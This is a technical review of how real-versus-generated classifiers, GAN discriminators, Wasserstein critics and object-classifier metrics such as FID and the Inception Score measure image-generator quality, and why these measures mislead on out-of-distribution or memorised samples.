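# Trained classifiers as measures of sample quality in generative models, and why they fail on out-of-distribution samples

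## What a real-versus-generated classifier measures

A generative model, or generator, is a program that produces new images after training on a collection of real ones. One easy way to measure the quality of its output is to train a second network to tell generated images from real photographs. This real-versus-generated classifier takes in an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the image comes from the real data. People commonly treat a high number as a sign of a good image. Much of this practice descends from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator and a classifier trained against each other, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

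People are better judges than any such network, but they are slow. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) showed each paid evaluator 50 real and 50 generated images and used the share of wrong answers as the generator's score, so 50% means the evaluators did no better than chance. One reliable score took 30 evaluators, ten minutes each, and $60. That is reasonable for a final comparison but impractical during training, when a developer wants a new score every few thousand steps. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) rules the method out for use during training, though it rates it more reliable than the automated measures. Ranking many generators takes far more work, and *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) needed over 1,000 participants and 207,000 responses to cover 41 of them.

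Statisticians normally score a model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to real data it was not trained on. For many generators, nobody can compute this probability. A GAN, for example, turns random noise into a picture, but there is no usable formula for the picture's probability. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call such models implicit.

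Likelihood is also a poor guide to how samples look, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015). If an excellent model is mixed with white noise so that 99 samples in 100 are noise, the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most log 100, about 4.61. By comparison, the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands, even on 32-by-32-pixel images. A lookup table of stored training images produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood on new data. A score that needs only samples is therefore attractive.

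### The output as a density ratio

A researcher trains the classifier on two sets of images, a positive set labelled "real" and a negative set labelled "not real". The negative images may come from the generator under test or from other generators, or they may be real images that somebody has deliberately damaged. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the correct labels. A large network can memorise its training images, so the researcher measures performance on images held out of training. An out-of-distribution sample is an image unlike anything in either set.

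Write p(x) for the probability density of image x in the real data and q(x) for its density in the negative data, and suppose the two sets are equally large. The usual training objective adds log D(x) for every real image and log(1 − D(x)) for every negative one, where D(x) is the classifier's output. Up to a constant factor, one particular image x contributes on average

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

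A flexible enough network can set its output at each x independently, so it is enough to maximise this expression point by point. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) spells out the step: the derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives p(1 − D) = qD, hence

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is the first proposition that Goodfellow and colleagues proved about their discriminator, the name for a classifier that trains jointly with the generator it judges. Rearranging gives

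D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x).

The right-hand side is the density ratio. An output of 0.8 corresponds to 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the image is four times as likely under the real data as under the negative data. An output of 0.5 means it is equally likely under both, and 0.99 means it is 99 times as likely under the real data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan derive the same result from Bayes' rule, which also shows that when the sets are unequal in size, the ratio must be multiplied by the number of negative examples per real one. With nine negatives per real image, an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 4 × 9 = 36.

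A ratio is needed because the density p(x) alone can be high for unrealistic images. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) illustrates the problem with many tosses of a coin slightly biased towards heads. The single most probable sequence is all heads, but that sequence would make anyone suspect a fault. Similarly, a distribution over natural photographs generally gives high density to a completely flat picture. The density p(x) measures how probable x would be if it were real, whereas an evaluator wants to know how probable it is that x is real, which cannot be determined without specifying where else x might have come from. Given a specific alternative q, the most powerful test between p and q is based on their ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

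A real classifier only approximates the ratio that an ideal one would give. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review written for physicists, notes that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite training data and sufficient network capacity. It recommends checking the classifier by weighting every generated sample by its estimated ratio and seeing whether the weighted samples reproduce the real distribution of some simple quantities. A visible mismatch shows that the classifier is unreliable, but a match is weaker evidence because the weighted samples may still differ from real ones in combinations of quantities that nobody plotted.

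The formula is also undefined for any image that has zero density under both p and q, because the ratio is then 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. The network still outputs a number for such an image, but training never constrained that number, which is how classifiers come to give high scores to images unlike anything they trained on.

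### A score relative to the negative set

Since q appears in the formula, the same picture can get very different scores depending on the negatives. For example, a flawless photograph might have p(x) = 4 in some arbitrary unit. If the negatives are white noise, q(x) is practically zero and the score is close to 1. If they come from a generator that produces such photographs exactly as often as they occur in the real data, q(x) = 4 and the score is 0.5. If the generator produces them four times as often as that, q(x) = 16 and the score is 0.2.

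A flawed image can also score high. A snapshot spoiled by camera shake scores 0.9 if such snapshots are nine times as common in the real data as in the negative set. More generally, Theis points out that the optimal critic depends on the distribution it evaluates. Scores from classifiers with different negative sets are therefore not on the same scale. Against a perfect generator, the ideal output is 0.5 for every image, including real photographs, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that an image is "half real".

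Mathematically, an image can be distinguishable from real images without being bad. A low score means that this kind of image is more common among the negatives than in the real data, and a visible flaw is only one possible reason for that.

### Resemblance, visible defects and preference

People who quote a classifier's score as "quality" may mean any of three properties. The formula directly concerns only one of them, resemblance to the training data, and what counts as resemblance depends entirely on the dataset. Theis gives the example of MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digits. An MNIST image is unrealistic as a natural photograph but perfectly realistic as an MNIST digit.

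A generated image can closely resemble the real data and still have visible defects. If the real images are blurry, a blurry output resembles them well. Zhou and colleagues note that some datasets look less realistic from the start because of their low resolution, and their results on faces are consistent with this. When StyleGAN, a GAN known for its faces, generated images at 64 by 64 pixels, evaluators judged 62.2% of them to be real and 39.3% of the real images to be generated. Their overall error rate was 50.7%, about what random guessing would give. On a newer dataset at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the error rate for StyleGAN was 27.6%. The higher error rate at the lower resolution does not mean that those faces were better pictures. The datasets also differ in more than resolution, so the comparison is only suggestive.

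A network can also pick up differences that no person would notice. A perfect match between the two distributions guarantees realism, but Theis argues that most applications require less, since a viewer sees only one or a few images, while an ideal statistical test can use infinitely many. A network can also miss differences that people do notice. Many automatic measures use the internal features of a network trained for object recognition, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that this training makes the features insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, to which people are very sensitive. A real-versus-generated classifier built on the same features would presumably be insensitive to them too.

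Human preference is even further from what the classifier measures. Someone may give an image of a sunset five stars out of five while being certain that a computer made it. Asking people to rate an image is a different experiment from asking them whether it is real or generated. Stein and colleagues chose the second question because they considered it less ambiguous than asking whether an image looks "photo-realistic". Neither p nor q contains information about what people like unless someone chose the positive set with that in mind, so a claim that a classifier tracks preference needs separate evidence from people.

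### One image or a whole generator

D(x) is a score for a single image. To score a generator, researchers summarise the classifier's outputs over many images, commonly as the mean output, the accuracy or the area under the ROC curve.

For the ideal classifier, the average of D(x) over samples from the generator that supplied the negative set is the integral of pq/(p + q), which is at most one half, with equality only when p and q are equal. If a generator's images average 0.9, the classifier is either far from ideal or was trained against negatives from another source, and the high score does not mean that the images are more realistic than real ones.

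Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly when every output above 0.5 counts as "real". With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best achievable accuracy is ½ + ½ TV(p, q), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If it is 0.2, accuracy can be at most 60%. This relationship gives the held-out accuracy of a newly trained classifier a clear statistical meaning, which the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) builds on.

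The ROC curve plots the share of real images that score above a threshold against the share of generated images that do, as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen real image scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC near 1 means that the classifier separates the two sets easily. According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, an AUC near 0.5 can mean either that the generator is faithful or that the classifier failed to learn the relevant differences.

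A classifier can learn to distinguish some real samples from generated ones and still have an AUC near 0.5, the value for random guessing. In *How to understand limitations of generative networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2024) imitated a flawed generator by taking simulated jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision, and deleting every jet above a certain mass. They then trained classifiers on 100,000 altered and 100,000 unaltered jets and combined 25 of them. The AUC was 0.495, but the density ratios had a long tail of high values made up solely of real jets, and selecting the jets with a ratio above 1.05 identified the missing heavy ones. Earlier work on the same data had found other distances between distributions more sensitive than the AUC and treated this as a weakness of classifiers. Das and colleagues agree that the AUC is insensitive, but they attribute this to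 how it summarizes the classifier's outputs, since the outputs themselves contained the information.

The jet experiment also shows why scoring generated images one at a time cannot detect missing variety. Every jet that survived the cut was ordinary, and the missing variety was evident from the scores of real examples that had no generated counterpart. The corresponding fault in image generation is mode collapse. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a generator producing only a few prototype samples, each meaningful in itself.

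In the extreme case, a generator returns the same excellent portrait every time. A fixed classifier gives the thousandth copy the same high score as the first, though a human rater would soon notice the repetition. Theis calls such a measure "memoryless". A classifier retrained on this generator's output would give the portrait a low score because q is now enormous at that one point, but that score would reflect the repetition rather than how the portrait looks. A generator that reproduces its training photographs can also pass an image-by-image test of realism, which is why Stein and colleagues treat fidelity, diversity and memorisation as separate properties.

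The usual alternative to a classifier scores whole sets of images from the outset. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced, passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network pretrained to recognise objects, and records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features for each set. It then measures the distance between the two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

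FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. *MIND* (2026) still describes FID as the de facto standard and gives 10,000 to 50,000 images as the usual sample size. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that comparisons between generators can depend on the sample size.

FID also has trouble measuring realism. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that real validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, score 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators score better, at about 1.5 or lower, and training one directly to reduce the distance lowered its score to 0.72, although generated images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. Stein and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, people mistook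 images from diffusion models (which build a picture by removing noise step by step) for real ones more often than GAN images, while FID often gave the GANs better scores. When they replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network that learned its features without labels, the disagreement with the human judges disappeared.

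## 2014 to 2018: from the GAN discriminator to a fresh classifier

A GAN's discriminator is a poor measure of image quality because of the way it and the generator train together. It already classifies images as real or generated, so it could be reused to score them without training another classifier.

Write D for the discriminator and G for the generator, which turns random noise z into an image G(z). Goodfellow and colleagues set the two against each other over one quantity,

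V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E denotes an average, over real images x in the left-hand term and over noise z in the right-hand one. Each update of the discriminator raises V and each update of the generator lowers it. The updates alternate, one for one in the original experiments. No real photograph ever enters the generator. It improves only by following the discriminator's gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that would make the image score higher.

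In theory, V measures the generator well. If the discriminator were always ideal, V would equal −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. V would then range from about −1.39 for a perfect generator to 0 for one whose images the discriminator can always tell from real ones.

In practice, the discriminator is not ideal. Training it to completion after every small change in the generator would take too long, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it would overfit on a finite dataset. V therefore depends on the state of the discriminator as well as on the generator, and a discriminator that lags behind its generator makes the generator look excellent. According to *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), training has to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can gain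 by changing alone, and this is not the same as reaching a low loss. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) reports that on a toy dataset, the loss curves had much the same shape whether the GAN converged, collapsed or diverged. The average loss was far lower in the run that diverged than in the one that converged. On real images, the losses of a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, oscillate. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) notes that developers mostly decide when to stop training by looking at samples.

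A discriminator also fits its own generator's latest output. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) trained a GAN on a Gaussian distribution, a problem easy enough to solve almost perfectly. The generator had mastered it by iteration 8,000, and from then on the discriminators were not useful for evaluating samples, even those from earlier, worse generators. Training against a near-perfect generator does not preserve a discriminator's ability to detect earlier mistakes. Discriminators that had trained against ten past versions of the generator kept this ability.

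### Swapped discriminators and tournaments

Since each GAN's discriminator knows its own generator too well, one early idea was to exchange them. Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, took two trained GANs, (G₁, D₁) and (G₂, D₂), and let each generator try to fool the other's discriminator. The result is a ratio of error rates:

r_sample = (error of D₁ on images from G₂) / (error of D₂ on images from G₁).

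A ratio above 1 favours G₂, but it could also mean that D₁ is the weaker discriminator. Im and colleagues therefore also compute r_test, the ratio of the two discriminators' errors on held-out real images, and declare a tie unless r_test is close to 1.

They compared versions of their own generator, which produces an image in one, three or five steps. On photographs of churches, the five-step version clearly beat the one-step version, with a sample ratio of 13.97 and a test ratio of 0.99. Other results were less convincing. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, they judged the three-step version better than the one-step version, with a sample ratio of 1.001 and a test ratio of 1.28. That looks like a tie under their own rule, which does not define "close to 1".

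A side experiment suggests that samples can be easy to distinguish from real data and still look good. Im and colleagues tested the three-step model's discriminator on handwritten digits from DRAW, a generator that trains without a discriminator. It classified only 10.6% of them as real, although Im and colleagues thought the digits looked very nice. They guess that DRAW's training smooths its digits, which makes them pleasant to look at but loses some of the statistical properties of real handwriting.

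Swapping compares only two models at a time and needs discriminators of similar strength, which can be hard to arrange. Olsson and colleagues extended the idea to a tournament. Discriminators saved at many points in training each judge a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and every wrong verdict counts as a win for the generator. Including real images prevents a discriminator from earning a high rating by calling everything fake. A generator's score is either its average win rate or a rating from Glicko2, a chess rating system that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. Using Glicko2 also allows many of the matches to be skipped. *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) used these ratings to select which GANs to breed from in an evolutionary algorithm.

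One tournament compared six models trained on images of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Five were GANs, three of which also supplied discriminators, and the sixth was an autoregressive model, which builds an image pixel by pixel. The ratings broadly agreed with a version of FID and with the experimenters' impression of the samples, including those from the autoregressive model, which none of the discriminators had trained on. This agreement is encouraging, but the experimenters judged the samples informally, and Olsson and colleagues offer no theory of when a discriminator should work on unfamiliar images.

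They also found cases where it did not, since a discriminator's training doesn't require it to reject images unlike any it has seen. When they put a few small black rectangles over real house numbers, the images scored somewhat worse than untouched ones. When the rectangles covered much or even all of the picture, the score dropped only slightly more than it did for a lightened photograph. They speculate that sharp edges are more typical of real images than of generated ones.

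Tournament ratings are also purely relative, so reproducing a score requires the same set of saved networks. Adding one GAN to a published tournament of N models can take up to 2N new matches.

### Critics trained only for evaluation

A discriminator reused from a GAN is still affected by how that GAN was trained. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, instead trained a separate network only for evaluation. They did not pass its gradients to the generator, so the generator could not adapt to that network's particular weaknesses.

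Their network was a critic, which outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The idea comes from Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*. A critic f trains to make the difference

E[f(real image)] − E[f(generated image)]

as large as possible, under a limit on how steeply f may change from one image to a similar one. The largest achievable difference is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

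Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with two parallel lines. Suppose the real data are spread evenly along a vertical line, and the generator's points lie along a parallel line a distance θ away. For every θ other than zero, a classifier can separate the two perfectly and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. An ideal classifier's loss is therefore the same at θ = 10 as at θ = 0.001, even though the generator has improved. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

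The constant of proportionality depends on the steepness limit, so critics' values from different experiments are not necessarily comparable. Danihelka and colleagues kept the constant roughly fixed by using the same architecture and weight bounds for every critic, which let them compare generators trained by different methods. Of three face generators trained by maximum likelihood, the deepest scored closest to the real data, as one would expect.

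The critic also showed that the generators had overfitted their training images. Danihelka and colleagues trained it on validation images, then used it to compare the generated faces with the generators' training images and with a separate test set. The generated faces were much closer to the training images than to the test images. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) soon adopted the independent critic as one of its three measures of GAN performance, along with measures of visual appeal and diversity.

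*Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (Im, Ma and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a Wasserstein critic gives better scores to GANs that were trained with a Wasserstein critic. It trained new critics from random starting weights with several GAN losses, applied them to three families of GAN, and found no such bias. On handwritten digits, for example, the Wasserstein critic gave the Wasserstein GAN a distance of 7.71 and a least-squares GAN a better distance of 4.50. However, the Wasserstein distances varied a good deal between repetitions, and the differences between the families were statistically significant only with the least-squares critic.

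They also asked five volunteers which of two sets of 100 generated images looked more realistic. The Wasserstein critic matched the volunteers' choice on 128 of 131 pairs, the least-squares critic on 122, and the Inception Score on 113. The Inception Score is a popular measure that is higher when an object-recognition network classifies the images confidently and the images cover many classes. This is good evidence for critics, but it comes from one dataset of tiny images and compares whole sets rather than single images.

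The Wasserstein critic matched human judgments best but also needed the most data. Im and colleagues checked how often a critic with only 300 validation images agreed with one that had 90,000. With the least-squares loss, the two agreed 88% of the time, but with the Wasserstein loss they agreed only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes a related failure. When trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic overfitted. Its losses on training and validation images diverged, and its value no longer reliably tracked sample quality.

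### The classifier two-sample test

A critic's distance has no natural unit. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, had already described a simpler procedure whose result is a percentage. Statisticians call any test of whether two samples come from the same distribution a two-sample test, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab trace the use of classifiers for this purpose back to 2003. Their classifier two-sample test (C2ST) has five steps:

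1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated images and label each one accordingly.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a new classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute the probability of an accuracy at least that high if the two distributions were identical, and conclude that they differ if this probability is below a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.

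The split matters because accuracy on the training images means very little. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones will share no image, with probability 1, even if their distributions are identical. A flexible network can therefore always label its training images perfectly.

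On held-out images, no classifier can beat guessing if the distributions are the same. Each verdict is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the number of correct verdicts among n test images, real and generated together, follows a binomial distribution. The accuracy has mean ½ and variance ½ × ½ / n, so for large n its distribution is approximately

N(½, 1/(4n)).

With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is √(1/40,000) = 0.005, so an accuracy of 51% is two standard deviations above chance. A classifier guessing at random would score that high only about 2.3% of the time.

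The power of the test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution and z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is 1.645 for α = 5%. The test reports a difference when the measured accuracy exceeds ½ + z/(2√n). That accuracy now varies around ½ + ε with variance (¼ − ε²)/n, so

power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

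If the true accuracy is 51%, a test detects the difference about 16% of the time with 1,000 images, about 64% with 10,000, and 99% with 40,000.

Images in the test part cannot be used for training. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences, which raises ε, but it needs more training images and so leaves fewer for the test. A simple classifier needs fewer training images but may miss the difference entirely.

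An accuracy near 50%, like an AUC near 0.5, is only weak evidence that a generator is good. A statistically significant result is stronger evidence that generated and real images differ, but the difference can be trivial. With a million test images, even 50.1% is two standard deviations above chance. When comparing generators, the accuracy is more informative than whether it passes the significance threshold.

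### Checkerboards and the "natural discriminator"

Lopez-Paz and Oquab then tried the test on GANs. They trained DCGANs on photographs of bedrooms and on faces, varying the width of both networks and the length of training from 1 to 200 passes through the data. The models' images ranged from poor to good. They evaluated each model on 10,000 held-out examples with a small neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and an older two-sample test that uses no classifier.

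On raw pixels, all the tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly, whatever the images looked like, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their output.

Such patterns can come from the way these generators enlarge an image. The supplement to the paper on swapped discriminators explains that a common enlarging layer inserts zeros between neighbouring values and then slides a filter over the result. A filter five values wide alternately covers three and two original values as it moves. Unless the learned weights compensate exactly, the output alternates slightly in strength, which forms a grid in two dimensions. A classifier can be right every time by detecting only this grid, without checking whether the bed has four legs.

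The grid may not have been the only artefact that gave generated images away. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes training a new discriminator against a frozen DCGAN. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the generator's samples were already very good. The paper attributes this to real and generated images each occupying a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, with little overlap between the two. As with the parallel lines, a classifier can separate them, and removing one artefact might leave it plenty of others to use.

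To get a more useful score, Lopez-Paz and Oquab gave the classifier features from ResNet-34, a network pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, instead of pixels. They argued that judging how natural an image looks requires a "natural discriminator" that responds to the kind of structure found in natural images. With these features, the tests gave different scores to different GANs, and they suggested using the rankings to choose between models and to decide when to stop training. They supported the rankings with example images and acknowledged that an objective evaluation was difficult.

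Using features instead of pixels makes the score usable, because a test that gives every model 100% cannot rank them. Developers in 2016 also cared more about recognisable bedrooms than about a faint checkerboard pattern. But the generated images are still as distinguishable from real ones as before. A fixed network can discard information from an image but cannot add any, so the best possible accuracy on features is never higher than on pixels. An accuracy of 50% on features shows at most that the features match, and a developer who relied on it might never learn that the images contained a checkerboard.

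The choice of pretrained network also becomes part of the definition of quality, and a network from an unsuitable domain can give misleading scores. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples and scored it with an Inception-style measure built on a network trained to recognise house numbers. The generator scored best before any training, and its scores got worse as the apples improved. ResNet-34 suits photographs of bedrooms far better, but nobody had shown that its features discard only details that people do not notice.

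Lopez-Paz and Oquab mention another way to avoid the ceiling at 100%, which is to use the area under the classifier's training curve as the score. A generator would then score better if the classifier took longer to learn to distinguish its samples from real ones. This would keep all the information in the pixels, but a crude artefact that is quick to learn would still dominate the result.

### Memorised training sets and neural network divergences

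A generator that copies its training photographs passes most of these tests, though Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a large enough sample would reveal the copying because images would repeat. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) builds on this observation and argues that any good measure must require a large sample from the generator.

Suppose a measure needs only m generated images to give an accurate score, and we replace the generator with a fixed list of m² of its own images. About 61% of random draws of m images from the list contain no repeats, and these look exactly like draws from the original generator. The measure must therefore give the list nearly the same score as the generator. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 224², so any measure that needs only 224 images will hardly distinguish the memorised training set from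 the full distribution behind it.

Gulrajani and colleagues tested existing measures by comparing a GAN's scores with those of a "model" that only returns CIFAR-10 training images. They then repeated the comparison on a small-image version of ImageNet to find how many training images a model would have to memorise to outscore a well-trained GAN.

| Measure | GAN, CIFAR-10 | Memorised training set, CIFAR-10 | Images to memorise to beat a GAN, ImageNet |
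|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 | 32 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence against test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 | more than 1 million |

By the Inception Score, 32 stored photographs are better than a GAN that can produce a great variety of new ones.

The measure in the bottom row is a neural network divergence, which is any score based on how well a newly trained network can tell two distributions apart. For their version, Gulrajani and colleagues trained a small convolutional critic for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, so it processed about 25 million generated images. That is enough for the critic to memorise a list of 50,000 images and recognise each one when it recurs. This overfitting, usually a problem in a classifier, makes the measure sensitive to copying. A smaller critic is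 less sensitive, and when each layer had a quarter as many channels, 32,768 memorised images were enough to beat the GAN.

The divergence was also stable, with a mean of 5.51 and a standard deviation of only 0.03 over fifty evaluations of the same GAN. In another run, Gulrajani and colleagues trained three new critics every 2,000 iterations, 300 in all. Two of each three used separate sets of test images and the third used training images. All three divergences fell steadily as the GAN trained. The GAN scored noticeably better against its training images than against test images, so the measure could detect partial overfitting as well as outright copying.

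However, each score requires a full training run and depends on the architecture, the training schedule and possibly even the software version, so two laboratories can compare scores only if they use identical implementations. The scarcity of real test images also biases the score, because a critic large enough to memorise the generator's output can memorise 10,000 test images too. Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs using test sets of 10,000 and 1.29 million images and found that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated, so the bias may leave rankings mostly intact, at least among GANs.

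Comparisons between different kinds of generator are harder to trust. On CIFAR-10 the GAN scored 12.97, an autoregressive model 16.17 and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, 18.11. Only the GAN beat the memorised training set, which scored 14.62. But the GAN was trained with the same loss as the critic that scored it, and Gulrajani and colleagues concede that this may explain its lead. They also reported the best of 64 GANs with randomly chosen settings, but the best of only 10 models of each other kind. The reassuring 2018 result from Im and colleagues doesn't show whether comparisons between different kinds of generator are fair, because every model in their study was a GAN.

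## 2015 to 2020: high scores for images unlike the training data

Training a new classifier for every generator takes time, so many researchers scored images with an existing object classifier. A classifier trained on ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, from breeds of dog to balloons, and outputs a probability for each. But it was trained only on photographs, so its outputs for other kinds of image can be badly misleading.

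### Object classifiers as quality scores

The best-known measure of this kind is the Inception Score, which comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. Let p(y|x) be the probability that Inception-v3 gives to class y for image x, and let p(y) be the average of these probabilities over all the generated images. The score is

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where E is an average over generated images and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite its logarithm as

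log IS = H(y) − H(y|x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y|x) is low when the network assigns each image confidently to one class, and H(y) is high when the images are spread evenly over the classes. The score can range from 1 to 1,000.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* found a high correlation between the Inception Score and the quality that human annotators reported. The paper attributes this to the score measuring "objectness", since people also judge images largely by whether they can recognise an object. Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, say that neither the Inception Score nor FID correlates well with human judgment. Barratt and Sharma accept that the Inception Score correlates with human judgment in much of its ordinary use.

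The formula uses no real images, so the score cannot show whether the output resembles the data the generator was meant to imitate. The score also depends on the choice of network. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with three versions of Inception that were about equally accurate, and got 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2. Differences of that size could account for some of the published improvements between generators. CIFAR-10 is also a poor match for a network trained on ImageNet. The network's average uncertainty about the class was 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.7 bits for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 bits for random noise, so on this measure CIFAR-10 was closer to noise than to ImageNet.

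Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, studied generators that produce an image of a requested class, so each image's label is the class requested. For GAN-test, they trained a classifier on real images and measured how often it assigned generated images to the requested class. For GAN-train, they trained a classifier on generated images and measured its accuracy on real ones.

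GAN-test mainly reflects the quality of individual images, while GAN-train is more sensitive to their variety. To check this, Shmelkov and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and treated them as a generator's output. As they increased the share of pixels replaced with salt-and-pepper noise from 1% to 20%, GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%, but GAN-train barely changed. In another trial, they added mild noise to both the full training set and a random 5,000 of its images. GAN-test was 95% for both sets, but GAN-train was 91% for the full set and 80% for the smaller one.

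Like any measure that scores images one at a time, GAN-test can't detect missing variety. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues seem to have encountered this limitation in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2023), where they repeatedly trained diffusion models on the previous model's output. When they used strong guidance, which ties each image closely to its requested class, a classifier trained on real MNIST digits remained nearly 100% accurate over all nine generations. The digits remained well formed but appeared to become more alike.

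GAN-test can separate generators that the older measures rate about equally. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, a GAN called SNGAN and a large Wasserstein GAN both had an FID of 15.6 and similar Inception Scores (9.3 and 9.1), but their GAN-test scores were 59.4% and 40.4%. It is unclear whether this gap reflects a difference in how good the images look. Shmelkov and colleagues showed five people pairs of images made for the same class and asked which was more realistic. The participants chose SNGAN over a smaller Wasserstein GAN in only 274 of 500 trials, which is not significantly different from chance, although the smaller model's GAN-test score was just 4.3%.

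Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that people miss subtle differences, but the gap between 59.4% and 4.3% is large. Another possible explanation is that the smaller GAN often ignored the requested class, since even an excellent picture of a truck counts as an error if the request was for a cat.

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Ravuri and Vinyals applied the idea behind GAN-train to much larger generators. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the generated images, and measured its accuracy on real photographs, which they called the Classification Accuracy Score. One evaluation took about ten hours and cost roughly $15.

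They compared BigGAN-deep, a large GAN, with VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting that restricts its input noise to typical values. Lowering this setting generally makes the images look better but less varied.

| Training images, 256 by 256 pixels | Classification Accuracy Score | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
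|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| Real photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.8 |

At the lowest truncation, BigGAN-deep's images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on those generated images was right only 5.1% of the time. The restored photographs had worse Inception Scores and FIDs than BigGAN-deep's images at truncation 1.0, even though they look nearly identical to the originals.

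A low Classification Accuracy Score doesn't always mean that the images are bad. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, some of the low-truncation images improved accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while images from the other generators reduced it. The low-truncation images were probably good but too similar to one another to replace a whole dataset.

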